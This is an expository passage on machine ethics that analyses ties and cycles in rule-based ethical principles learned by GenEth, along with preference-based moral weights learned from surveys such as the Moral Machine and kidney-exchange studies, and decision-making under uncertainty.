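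Staying in the lane, which means hitting the person, is two steps better on lane-keeping, so it meets the first clause of the final driving principle, lane ≥ 1. Leaving the lane, which means crossing a line on the road, is four steps better on preventing harm, so it meets the third clause, harm prevention ≥ 1. Because each action meets a clause, the two are tied.

The cause is a gap in the training cases. Lane-keeping was the deciding duty only in case 2, the weaving driver, where nobody was in danger. The lane clause fit the cases without a harm bound, so GenEth didn't add one. The speed clause has a harm bound because, in the drive to hospital, keeping to the speed limit conflicted with preventing harm.

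The principle can't be ranking the two actions as equally good. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, states that if x is better than y, and y is exactly as good as z, then x is better than z. But the principle ranks a second way of leaving the lane, two steps better on the driver's autonomy and otherwise the same, above the first, and this second way still ties with staying in lane, because staying in lane still meets the lane clause.

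Ties like this are familiar outside machine ethics. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces. Neither choice seems definitely better, but they don't seem equally good either. Broome argues that such comparisons are vague. The tie over the lane is different, because most people could easily settle it.

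The same gap appears elsewhere in the driving principle, whose five duties make ten pairs. For each pair, suppose that one action is two steps better on one duty, the other action is two steps better on the other duty, and nothing else differs. The principle ranks one action above the other for only four pairs: lane over autonomy, speed limit over autonomy, harm over autonomy, and harm over speed limit. The actions tie for the other six, including preventing a collision against preventing harm to people.

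Some ties occur even when no duties conflict. Suppose one action prevents a serious collision, another makes one worse, and the two are otherwise identical. The first should obviously be preferred, and it does meet the collision clause. But the second meets clause 5, which sets bounds on every duty except preventing collisions, so the two tie.

Across all 18,225 combinations of differentials that the published scales allow, the principle holds in both directions for 12,995 (71%), so the six cases leave most combinations tied. Many of these combinations would never occur on a road, so 71% is not an estimate of how often a car would face a tie.

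### Ties that do not carry over

Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation, which divides actions into groups of equally preferable actions and ranks the groups by preference. A program could then sort any list of actions and take the first.

The driving principle holds in at least one direction for every pair, so it leaves no pair unranked. However, two actions that each tie with a third do not always tie with each other. Take three actions that differ only in autonomy, such as leaving the driver alone (+1), sounding a warning (0) and taking control (−1). Clause 5 allows a loss of one step on autonomy, so it holds in both directions between neighbouring actions, and they tie. But taking control is two steps worse than leaving the driver alone, and no clause allows that when nothing else differs, so leaving the driver alone ranks above taking control.

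These three actions can't go into ranked groups, because the ties would put all three in one group, while the verdict on the first and third would put those two in different groups. The series of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, has the same structure.

A sorting program's answer may then depend on the order of its input. Suppose the program compares neighbours in the list and swaps them only when the later one is strictly preferable. If the list starts as "take control, warn, leave alone", both neighbouring pairs tie and the program swaps nothing. It ranks taking control first, even though leaving the driver alone is strictly preferable. If the list starts in the opposite order, the program again swaps nothing, and leaving the driver alone comes first.

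GenEth could not have learned a better principle from the six cases, because every action in them scores either +1 or −1 on autonomy, so none of the cases involved a one-step difference.

### A cycle in the eldercare robot's principle

The eldercare robot's principle has ten clauses and seven duties. The table gives each clause's lower bounds in the order Liao and colleagues print them. "Readiness" mostly concerns the robot's battery, and "interaction" is the duty to minimise time without interaction.

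| Clause | Honouring commitments | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Interaction | Autonomy | Preventing immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| u2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
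| u8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

Consider three possible actions:

- a = (0, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 1) gets the patient moving, but does some harm and reduces interaction.
- b = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1) avoids harm and respects autonomy, but leaves the patient immobile.
- c = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has no bearing on any duty.

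| Comparison | Differentials | Clause that holds | Why no clause holds in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | (0, 0, −2, 0, −1, −1, 2) | u1 | b is two steps worse on immobility, and no clause allows more than one. |
| b over c | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1) | u10 | c is worse on harm, which only u1 and u2 allow. u1 needs a two-step gain on immobility, and u2 allows no loss of autonomy. |
| c over a | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, −1) | u10 | a is worse on harm. u1 again needs a two-step gain on immobility, and u2 allows no loss of interaction. |

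So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The cycle comes from a threshold. Moving from a to c gives up one step on immobility for less harm, which is an improvement under u10. Moving from c to b makes the same trade. Together the two moves give up two steps on immobility, and under u1 a loss of that size is decisive regardless of harm. The sorting program described above would put a, b or c first, depending on the order in which it received them.

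The robot may never face these three actions together. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives the degrees of the robot's six actions when a reminder is due, and Liao and colleagues give those for a patient who has refused medication. In both situations, the ten clauses rank all 15 pairs of actions with no ties or cycles.

A third published situation, in which the battery is low, does contain a tie. Charging is three steps better on readiness and two steps worse on doing good than looking for a task, which exactly meets u9. Looking for a task meets u4. Liao and colleagues list only the second result. The tie does not change what the robot does there, because warning the patient beats both actions, but it might matter if the patient had taken the medicine.

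### Must a cycle be an error?

Broome holds that every comparative, from "redder than" to "better than", is transitive as a matter of logic. On this view, a relation that contains a cycle isn't "ethically better than", even if its designer calls it that. Cases where neither thing is better don't violate transitivity, because it applies only when x is better than y and y is better than z.

The philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned this for decades. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) asks people to choose between a pain and a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He also asks them to choose between two very long lives, one with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, the other with 16 bites a month and no torture. He estimates that well over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the shorter, more intense pain and the life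 without torture.

The two answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. Consider a series of lives that starts with the one containing torture, where the pain becomes slightly milder but much longer at each step. Each life is worse than the one before, according to the first answer. The only extra pain in the last life amounts to one more mosquito bite a month. Transitivity implies that this life is worse than the one with torture, which contradicts the second answer.

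Temkin once concluded that transitivity fails. He now thinks that claim was too strong, and calls his arguments impossibility arguments. They show that people must give up transitivity or one of the two judgements about pain, and he finds all three very hard to give up.

Options a, b and c keep the same degrees throughout the robot's cycle. This rules out one explanation for a failure of transitivity, that an option's value changes with what it is compared to. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that transitivity can fail even when values never change, provided they have several dimensions that combine non-additively. Clauses of lower bounds combine duties non-additively.

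A cycle in a program could therefore accurately record what ethicists think, if Temkin's doubts are right. The robot's cycle has much weaker support than the one about pain, because it came from generalising other verdicts and there is no sign that an ethicist considered these three comparisons. A designer should ask the ethicists about all three. If they reject one, the principle is wrong by their standard. If they insist on all three, they disagree with Broome, and the machine needs a separate rule for choosing within a cycle. Temkin points out that the usual method of comparing options two at a time and discarding the loser depends on transitivity.

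### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to add the missing conflicts as training cases. Anderson and Anderson say that more cases are likely to refine the driving principle, but the result depends on which cases are added. If an ethicist enters the case of the person in the road, GenEth must add a harm bound to the lane clause, and the smallest bound that works is −3. Staying in lane would then still tie with leaving it whenever the difference in harm was three steps or less. It is better to enter a case with the *smallest* difference in harm that should outweigh lane-keeping. A case with a one-step difference in autonomy would likewise break the ties between neighbouring actions, though ethicists may find such fine differences hard to judge. The number of conflicts to cover also grows quickly, as seven duties make 21 pairs, before counting conflicts among three or more.

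A designer could instead require transitivity during learning, which is easy to test. The designer adds the bounds of two clauses, duty by duty, and raises any sum below the lowest possible differential to that value. The result is the worst total that two successive comparisons can produce. The principle is transitive if the result for every pair of clauses, including each clause paired with itself, meets at least one clause. The test takes 15 of these sums for the driving principle and 55 for the robot's. Both principles fail because each has a sum that meets no clause. Adding the driving principle's clause 5 to itself allows a loss of two steps on autonomy, and adding the robot's u10 to itself allows a loss of two steps on immobility.

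However, this requirement can rule out verdicts that ethicists agree on. The four MedEthEx verdicts already produce a cycle if the program may apply them to any action with degrees from −2 to 2. In the following list, each action beats the one before it, and the first beats the last:

(2, 2, −1), (−2, −2, 2), (0, 0, 0), (2, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 1), (−2, 2, −1), (−2, 0, 1), (0, 2, −1), (0, 0, 1)

The degrees are for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Each step adds the differentials of one of the four cases, starting with (−4, −4, 3) from the antibiotic case. Any rule that uses only differentials and reproduces the four verdicts must contain this cycle, whatever its form. The cycle never arises in MedEthEx, because a clinician has only two options and the autonomy scale omits 0 and −2. It could arise if someone reused the verdicts for a robot with many actions. The cycle can be avoided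 by changing the codes, as with the weighted sum earlier, or by basing the rule on whole action vectors.

The third repair leaves the principle unchanged and reports its ties and cycles to a person. Like handing over disputed cases, this works only if the machine can wait, and frequent ties would soon exhaust the person who receives the reports. Each report should at least list the clauses that held in each direction and the cases they were learned from, so that the person can see whether the actions are evenly matched or the training cases never covered the conflict.

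Formal verification can catch some of these problems before a machine is in use. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system that ranks an unmanned aircraft's plans by the ethical principles they violate. Its developers used model checking, which examines the possible runs of a program, to verify that the agent chose a plan violating a principle only if all the other options were worse. Any choice from a cycle would fail this test, because another option is always better.

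### A checklist

1. Report agreement with ethicists separately for new questions and for ethicists outside the project, along with how often the ethicists agree with one another.
2. For each pair of duties, find a training case in which those two conflict and nothing else decides the matter. If there isn't one, ask for a verdict.
3. Compare pairs of actions that differ on a single duty, and check that the better one wins.
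4. Add the bounds of every pair of clauses and look for sums that meet no clause.
5. Sort the actions the machine is likely to face in several different starting orders, and see whether the first choice changes.
6. Show ethicists all the comparisons in a cycle together.
7. Decide what the machine does while a tie is waiting for a person.

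## Estimating moral weights from many people's choices

GenEth learns from verdicts on which ethicists agree, and Anderson and Anderson would keep machines out of decisions on which ethicists disagree. Researchers who use the statistical approach instead expect conflicting answers. They ask many people to choose between pairs of options, treat each choice as noisy evidence, and estimate how much weight people give to each feature. The method can handle these conflicts because it predicts how often people will choose an option, not which option is right.

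### The Bradley-Terry model

Researchers often use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version with features, each option is a list of feature values, and its score is a weighted sum of them. The chance that someone picks option a over option b depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = Σ (weight of feature i × differential of a over b on feature i).

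If d is 0, the chance is 50%. As d grows, the chance approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney. Patient a would live 10 more years and has one dependant. Patient b would live 20 more years and has none. Suppose also that the weights are 0.8 for every ten years of life and 0.5 for each dependant, both invented for this example. Patient a would live ten fewer years than b but has one more dependant, so d = −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, and the chance of choosing a is 1 / (1 + e^0.3) ≈ 43%.

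Doubling both weights would leave b ahead but lower a's chance to 35%. Choices alone therefore can't show whether large weights mean that someone cares a great deal about the features or only that they answer consistently.

A program fits the weights by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose the person chose b. The weights above gave that answer a probability of 57%. With a weight of 1.0 on dependants, d would be 0.2 and the probability only 45%, so this answer is evidence for the lower weight. The program multiplies the probabilities of all the person's answers and adjusts the weights until the product is as large as possible. The search is easy because the logarithm of the product has no local maxima below the highest one.

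A short questionnaire can leave the weights almost undetermined. If someone answers 14 questions about options with 23 features, many sets of weights will usually fit every answer. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weights grow, so no set is best. Researchers can penalise large weights, or assume that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that one person's answers help to estimate another's.

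### The Moral Machine

The best-known data of this kind come from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, to build a system that could make such decisions. Each option had 23 features: whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were of each of 20 character types (such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs), and how many there were in total.

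The team fitted a separate set of weights for each visitor using the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which works like the Bradley-Terry model except that its curve is based on the normal distribution. A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the team averaged all the weights in advance. The car would score its options with the averaged weights and choose the one with the highest score.

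Noothigattu and colleagues justify this last step by treating it as a vote. They imagine a population whose rankings follow the averaged model and prove that many common voting rules, including plurality and the Borda count (which awards points by rank), would place the highest-scoring option among the winners. This means the designer doesn't have to choose between these rules.

However, the theorem is about the imagined population, and the real one might vote differently. Suppose three voters have d = 1, 1 and −3 for option a over option b. In this model, the first two would choose a 84% of the time and the third almost never, so a would receive about 56% of the votes. But the average of the three differences is −1/3, so the car would choose b. The third voter outweighs the other two because their views are stronger, or perhaps only more consistent.

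Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. In tests on 3,000 dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count based on the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options, and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure what averaging loses, not the accuracy of the individual models, which Noothigattu and colleagues tested separately using simulated voters and ten features. The fitted weights gave the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter, and 92.4% with 100. Moral Machine visitors gave half as many answers as the simulated voters who gave 30, and their options had more than 20 features.

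Some of the same researchers later worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Rachel Freedman and colleagues took a similar approach to kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The matching algorithm looks for a plan with the most transplants possible, and several plans may tie. Freedman's team asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient and used their answers to estimate a weight for each type. The weights were used only to break ties, by choosing the plan whose treated patients had the highest total weight.

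Noothigattu and colleagues object to adding these weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times the old patient's, but treating the young patient isn't necessarily nine times as valuable.

The choice of scale can change how two plans rank. Suppose three types of patient have weights of 9, 3 and 1. Treating one patient of the first type and one of the third gives a total of 10, while treating two of the second type gives 6. The logarithms of these weights fit the workers' answers equally well, but on that scale the two plans tie, because log 9 + log 1 = log 3 + log 3.

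### Prejudice in the weights

A model fitted to people's choices reproduces whatever influences those choices, including prejudice. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small neural network on Moral Machine data. It correctly predicted 77% of the choices in scenarios it had not been trained on. They then estimated how much the presence of each character type changes the probability that the network favours a group.

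| Character in the group | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +12 |
| Baby in a stroller | +11 |
| Girl | +9 |
| Boy | +8 |
| Homeless person | −4 |
| Cat | −5 |
| Old woman | −6 |
| Criminal | −10 |

In the estimated weights, a homeless person counts against a group almost as much as a cat does. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on aggregate preferences inherits cultural biases.

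The network mostly behaved like a weighted sum, although it could have combined characters in more complicated ways. When the team extracted one weight per character type and added the weights, the sums gave the same answer as the network in 92% of 350,000 scenarios. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 78%.

A designer could delete objectionable features, but someone has to decide which features those are. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that omitting race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting values are neither culturally accurate nor ethically grounded. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using the Moral Machine as a benchmark for machine ethics because doing so treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

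Noothigattu and colleagues claim more modestly that their system can arguably reach "credible" decisions. They would use it only when no technical measure could avoid the accident and no applicable law settled the matter. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* points out that a credible decision may still be unethical.

### Unstable answers and missing reasons

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each person has fixed weights and that their answers vary randomly around those weights. Research on kidney allocation has cast doubt on this assumption. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) cite work by Kyle Boerstler and colleagues in 2024 and by Vijay Keswani and colleagues in 2025 as evidence that people can find pairwise comparisons hard, answer them inconsistently, and have little confidence in their answers. Asking more questions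 will average out the inconsistency if it is only noise, but it won't help if people reason in a way that no weighted sum can capture.

One of Keswani's interviews suggests that both things happen. A participant faced the earlier choice between a patient with 10 more years and one dependant and a patient with 20 more years and none. The participant said that, for a parent, ten years could be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". On this view, ten years are worth more to someone with a young child, which violates the independence condition that an additive score requires. A weighted sum gives those years the same value for every patient. A designer could add a feature that combines years and dependants, but only after learning that people reason this way, and their choices alone might not reveal that.

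### Concerns about the whole rule

Flanigan and Si identify a problem that would remain even if people answered every question consistently. Some moral concerns are about a pattern of decisions. For example, if someone wants kidneys to be spread fairly across groups, who should get one today depends on who received the others. A concern is separable if the choice it supports in one case doesn't depend on what is decided in other cases. Saving as many people as possible is separable, but egalitarianism, proportional shares and equal treatment of similar people generally are not.

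Their model starts from complete decision rules, each of which fixes an outcome for every possible case. A person has several *priorities*, such as egalitarianism or loyalty to family. Each priority assigns a value to every complete rule, and each has a weight. To answer a question about one case, the person has to consider what the rule might do in all the others, which Flanigan and Si call the background. For each priority and each background, the model computes

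gap = value of the rule if it chooses y in this case − value of the rule if it chooses z in this case,

with the background held fixed. It then combines the gaps across all backgrounds, for instance by averaging them, and adds up the results for the different priorities according to their weights.

For a separable priority, the gap is the same against every background, so averaging over backgrounds loses no information. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley-Terry model and related models are exactly the special case in which every priority is separable and the person can always decide.

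The main example has two recipients, a and b, and two equally likely cases. In each case, one of them receives one good. The person answering the questions is mostly egalitarian but also favours family, and recipient a is a relative. The table uses weights of 0.9 for egalitarianism and 0.1 for family.

| Rule | Egalitarian value | Family value | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to a | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
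| First to a, second to b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| First to b, second to a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the person is now asked who should get the first good. If the second goes to b, giving the first to a rather than b raises the egalitarian value from 0 to 1, a gap of +1. If the second goes to a, giving the first to a rather than b lowers the value from 1 to 0, a gap of −1. The average gap is 0, so egalitarianism doesn't affect the answer. The family gap is +0.5 in both cases, so the person answers "a". The same reasoning gives "a" for the second good.

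Someone who cares only about family would give exactly the same answers, so a program that assumes separable concerns will give both goods to a. By the person's own weights, that rule is worth 0.10, while either even split is worth 0.95 and the worst possible rule is worth 0.

The proof covers any priority whose gap is +δ against half of the backgrounds and −δ against the other half. Swapping the two options reverses every sign, which only reorders the gaps. Any method of combining the gaps that ignores their order therefore gives the same result for both options, and the priority cancels out. Deleting it from the model changes at most how noisy the answers appear. Unlimited data and a better program wouldn't help, because a strict egalitarian and someone who barely cares about equality would give the same answers.

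Less symmetrical concerns affect a person's answers, but a program can misinterpret those answers. Suppose the person's only aim is for a to receive 55% of the goods and b 45%. With two equally likely cases, an even split comes closest to that aim. Giving the first good to a rather than b scores 0.6 better if b gets the second good, and 0.4 worse if a does. The average is +0.1 in favour of a, so the person answers "a" in both cases, and the program concludes that a should get everything.

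This is a mathematical result about an idealised respondent who considers every background equally. Someone asked about a single kidney may have one background in mind, such as how hospitals allocate kidneys now. An egalitarian concern would then affect their answer, but the program might still wrongly record it as a preference about the type of patient.

A questioner can avoid some of the trouble by stating the background, as in "a has already received one good; who should get the next?" Part of the concern then becomes an ordinary feature of the case: how much each recipient has had so far. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, translating each priority into a formula that assigns values to whole rules, and using comparisons to estimate the weights. They acknowledge that a priority can often be formalised in several reasonable ways. For priorities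 that cancel out completely, this method would also need other kinds of question.

Expert verdicts on pairs of actions have the same limitation. An ethicist with the priorities in the table who worked through the two cases in GenEth one at a time would also enter "a" twice.

### Conflict and indifference

A probability near 50% can arise because someone is indifferent between the options or because they are torn between strong reasons on both sides. In Flanigan and Si's examples, a person might be indifferent about whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but conflicted about whether it spares their mother or 1,000 strangers. The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish between these cases because it uses only the difference between the two options' scores.

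Flanigan and Si keep the evidence for each option separate. They call the sum of the two amounts the *valence* and the difference between them the *decisiveness*. A person is indifferent if the valence is below a threshold, and in conflict if the valence is above it but the decisiveness is only a small fraction of the valence. In the kidney example, the reasons for b weigh 0.8 and those for a weigh 0.5, so the decisiveness is 0.3, or 23% of the valence of 1.3. This would count as a conflict under the 25% cutoff they use in one of their simulations.

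The participant who faced that choice seems to have found it difficult, saying "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si coded Keswani's 20 interview transcripts, each containing three kidney comparisons, by hand and with a language model. They looked for statements of difficulty, self-correction, going back and forth, hedging, and discomfort with having to choose. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one of these signs, and eight showed them in at least two comparisons.

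Those numbers probably overstate how often people were unable to decide. The coding instructions count phrases such as "I think maybe" and "probably" as hedging, but people also use them about decisions they find fairly easy. The eight participants with repeated signs are better evidence of indecision.

### Allowing people not to decide

Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when a questionnaire forces undecided people to answer. They gave each simulated person weights on five features, then tried to recover those weights with a program that assumed the Bradley-Terry model. When undecided, some people flipped a coin, some used the most important feature that could decide between the candidates, and some favoured the candidate most similar to themselves.

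| How undecided people answered | Value lost on an average decision | Value lost on the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The percentages are shares of the value at stake. Forced answers did little harm to typical decisions but much more to the worst ones. The estimated weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters if people publish the weights as a statement of what people value.

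In a second set of simulations, people could say they were undecided. This made the estimated weights more accurate, even compared with forced choices from ideal respondents who answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. With moderate indecision, the error in the weights (on a scale from 0 to 2) was 0.014 after 100 questions, against 0.16 for the ideal forced choices and 0.34 when undecided answers were discarded. When undecided answers were used, the error was already below 0.05 after about 25 questions, a realistic number for a survey.

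Undecided answers are informative because they show that the reasons on each side are nearly equal in strength, which narrows the possible weights from both directions. A choice of b over a shows only that the reasons for b are stronger. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent barely sped up learning, but a machine would still need that distinction to determine when to hand a decision back.

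The simulations assume that people report indecision accurately, but Flanigan and Si note that real respondents might use the option to avoid thinking. The program also chose its own questions, and the benefit may be smaller when questions are chosen at random. At the most extreme level of indecision tested, the ideal forced answers did better.

### Weights that people can read and edit

People may be able to correct the weights inferred from their choices if they can see them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system for this and tested it on everyday moral dilemmas with 450 participants. A language model first proposed reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed them into ten named dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony, tradition, efficiency and privacy. The system then fitted Bradley-Terry weights on these dimensions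 to each participant's 20 choices.

After each choice, some participants also saw short statements of what the system would infer from it. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could move it along a five-step scale. The system adjusted the fitted weights towards these corrections.

The researchers measured how well each version predicted choices left out of the fitting. The ten named dimensions improved accuracy by 8.1 percentage points over ten random directions in the underlying text representation. Keeping or removing statements added another 4.5 points, and the five-step scale added 2.3. The corrections helped most when the system had been fitted to only a few choices.

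The 8.1-point gain is measured against an arbitrary set of dimensions, which is a weak baseline. The named dimensions also predicted choices better than a stronger baseline, the ten directions along which the dilemmas vary most. However, a dimension that predicts choices may not be a moral reason. For example, the list for moral dilemmas includes "informality", which few ethicists would call a duty.

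A participant's approval is weak evidence that the weights are right. In a parallel study about films, participants who kept or removed statements clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, but their corrections did not make the predictions more accurate (the change was −0.7 points). Wojtowicz and colleagues found the same preference in the moral study, where the corrections did improve accuracy. An editable profile lets people object to an inference, but its makers still need to test it against choices.

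### More than two options

All of these methods have people choose between two options at a time, but people may want neither. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept a central aim from each side, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a new stakeholder or a longer time span. Five people judged each dilemma, and the team took the majority's choice.

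When people had written the extra options, the majority chose the compromise in 34.8% of dilemmas and the reframed option in 25.6%, for a total of 60.4%. When a language model had written them, the total was 62.2%. Among the dilemmas drawn from film plots, those about safety and security were an exception, in that people rarely chose either extra option.

The extra options also changed which values people's choices expressed. In the dilemmas based on films, the share of choices expressing justice fell by 3.7 percentage points and the share expressing truthfulness by 3.5, while the share expressing wisdom rose by 5.8. Weights estimated from forced choices between two actions may therefore reflect what people do when their preferred action is missing.

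A weighted sum also has trouble with compromises. If a compromise lies exactly halfway between two options on every feature, its score is the average of theirs, so it can never score higher than both. Real compromises often keep more than half of each aim, so the results of Choi and colleagues don't refute weighted sums. But if people prefer an exactly halfway option to both extremes, no set of weights on those features will reproduce that preference. A designer can learn whether people have this preference only by including halfway options in the questions.

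### Public choices or expert verdicts

Public choices are the better source when the question is partly about what the affected people want. No ethicist has special authority over how a Pittsburgh charity should weigh travel distance against need, and the decision affects its donors, volunteers and recipients. The statistical method can use their choices without first removing the contradictions, and it can estimate how divided they are. Its weights also avoid the cycles and most of the ties that GenEth's clauses can produce.

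Expert verdicts are better where popular opinion is likely to be prejudiced or poorly informed. An ethicist can refuse to count homelessness against a pedestrian, whereas weights fitted to people's choices include whatever penalty those people apply. Experts can also use rules that a weighted sum can't express, such as the rule behind MedEthEx's four verdicts under their published codes. They need only a few cases, and each can serve as a precedent, while a fitted weight combines all the answers and can't be traced to a single case.

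A system could use experts to choose the features and set the hard constraints, then use the public's weights to decide among the remaining options. Freedman's kidney exchange already has roughly this structure, since the workers' preferences affect only the choice between plans that treat the same number of patients. The experts would still have to decide which of the public's preferences are legitimate, and people who disagree with that decision would have reason to reject the result.

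## Filling in the degrees when outcomes are uncertain

Whether a principle came from ethicists' verdicts or the public's choices, it compares actions by their degrees, so a person or machine has to supply those degrees. In MedEthEx, a health worker could judge how much harm a patient's refusal risked. A robot has to estimate these degrees from sensors that may be wrong and predictions that are at best probable.

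### From perceptions to degrees

The eldercare robot whose ten clauses allow a cycle is a good example, because its makers published the steps between sensing and acting. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, describe a simulated version and a physical one. The robot sums up its situation in ten perceptions, which Liao and colleagues list. Each is either true or false:

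- The battery is low; the battery is fully charged.
- It is time for a medication reminder; the robot has given one; the patient has refused the medication.
- The patient has been immobile for a long time; the robot has engaged him; there has been no interaction.
- The robot has warned the patient; he has ignored a warning.

Ten perceptions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, although some make no sense, such as a battery that is both low and full. The project's ethicist supplied the degrees for a set of example situations, and a learning program built a decision tree from them. For any set of perceptions, the tree returns a table of six actions by seven duties. The robot sorts the actions with its principle and performs the first one.

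In one published situation, the battery is full, the robot has reminded the patient to take his medicine, and he has refused. The tree gives every action 0 on interaction and on preventing immobility. On the other five duties it returns these degrees:

| Action | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Readiness | Honouring commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Notify | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
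| Seek task | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The rows are in the order the principle gives, so the robot warns the patient. Warning means telling him that the robot will contact an overseer if he keeps refusing, while notifying means contacting the overseer now. The two actions do equally well on avoiding harm and equally badly on doing good. They differ only on autonomy, where warning is one step better because it pressures the patient but leaves him the chance to change his mind, whereas notifying bypasses him.

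Much of the moral judgement in this result comes from the tree. Reminding scores −1 on avoiding harm here, presumably because another reminder would leave the patient without his medicine. The principle takes only that number as input. The robot learns both the tree and the principle from its ethicist, so checking only the principle leaves the judgements in the tree unexamined.

### When the robot misperceives

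Anderson and colleagues give another table for the same robot, covering a moment when a reminder is due. Reminding scores +1 on honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, so reminding ranks first.

Suppose the patient has refused his medicine, but the robot has no record of the reminder or the refusal, and its tree returns this second table. The robot will remind him again, which is the worst of the six actions in his actual situation. It has applied the principle correctly, but to the wrong numbers. If someone asks for an explanation, the robot can truthfully report that reminding honours a commitment, so the explanation won't reveal the error.

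Other errors do not affect the choice of action. Liao and colleagues consider a robot whose sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged. They give it two rules: a low battery is not fully charged, and a fully charged battery is not low unless something is wrong with it. The robot also perceives that the battery is abnormal, which disables the second rule, so it concludes that the battery is low. Without that perception, the two rules would defeat each other and the conflict would remain. Charging now scores 2 on readiness instead of 1, but warning still comes first, so the robot would have acted the same way with either reading.

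A designer can find the perceptions that matter by switching each one in turn and seeing whether the first action changes. It is worth improving the sensors for those perceptions or asking the patient about them.

### Multiplying degrees by probabilities

The robot can go wrong if it settles on the most likely situation and then ranks the actions, even when it has judged the probabilities correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without completely curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which.

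Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows that either drug B or drug C would be better for the patient. A program that settled which drug was the cure before ranking them would never rank A first. It would rank B first if it treated B as the cure and C first if it treated C as the cure, with A second in both cases.

The usual solution is to multiply each outcome's degree by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a cure counts as 2, relief as 1 and death as −2. If drug A is certain to bring relief, it scores 1. Drugs B and C each score 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, so the program prescribes A.

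Suppose new evidence makes it 80% likely that B is the cure. Drug B then scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2, so the program prescribes it despite a 20% chance that it will kill the patient. As with JEREMY's pleasure codes, the result depends on the distances between the numbers as well as their order. To rule out drug B at this risk, the code for death must be below −3. If the risk of death were 1%, the code would have to be below −98, but the scale only runs from −2 to 2.

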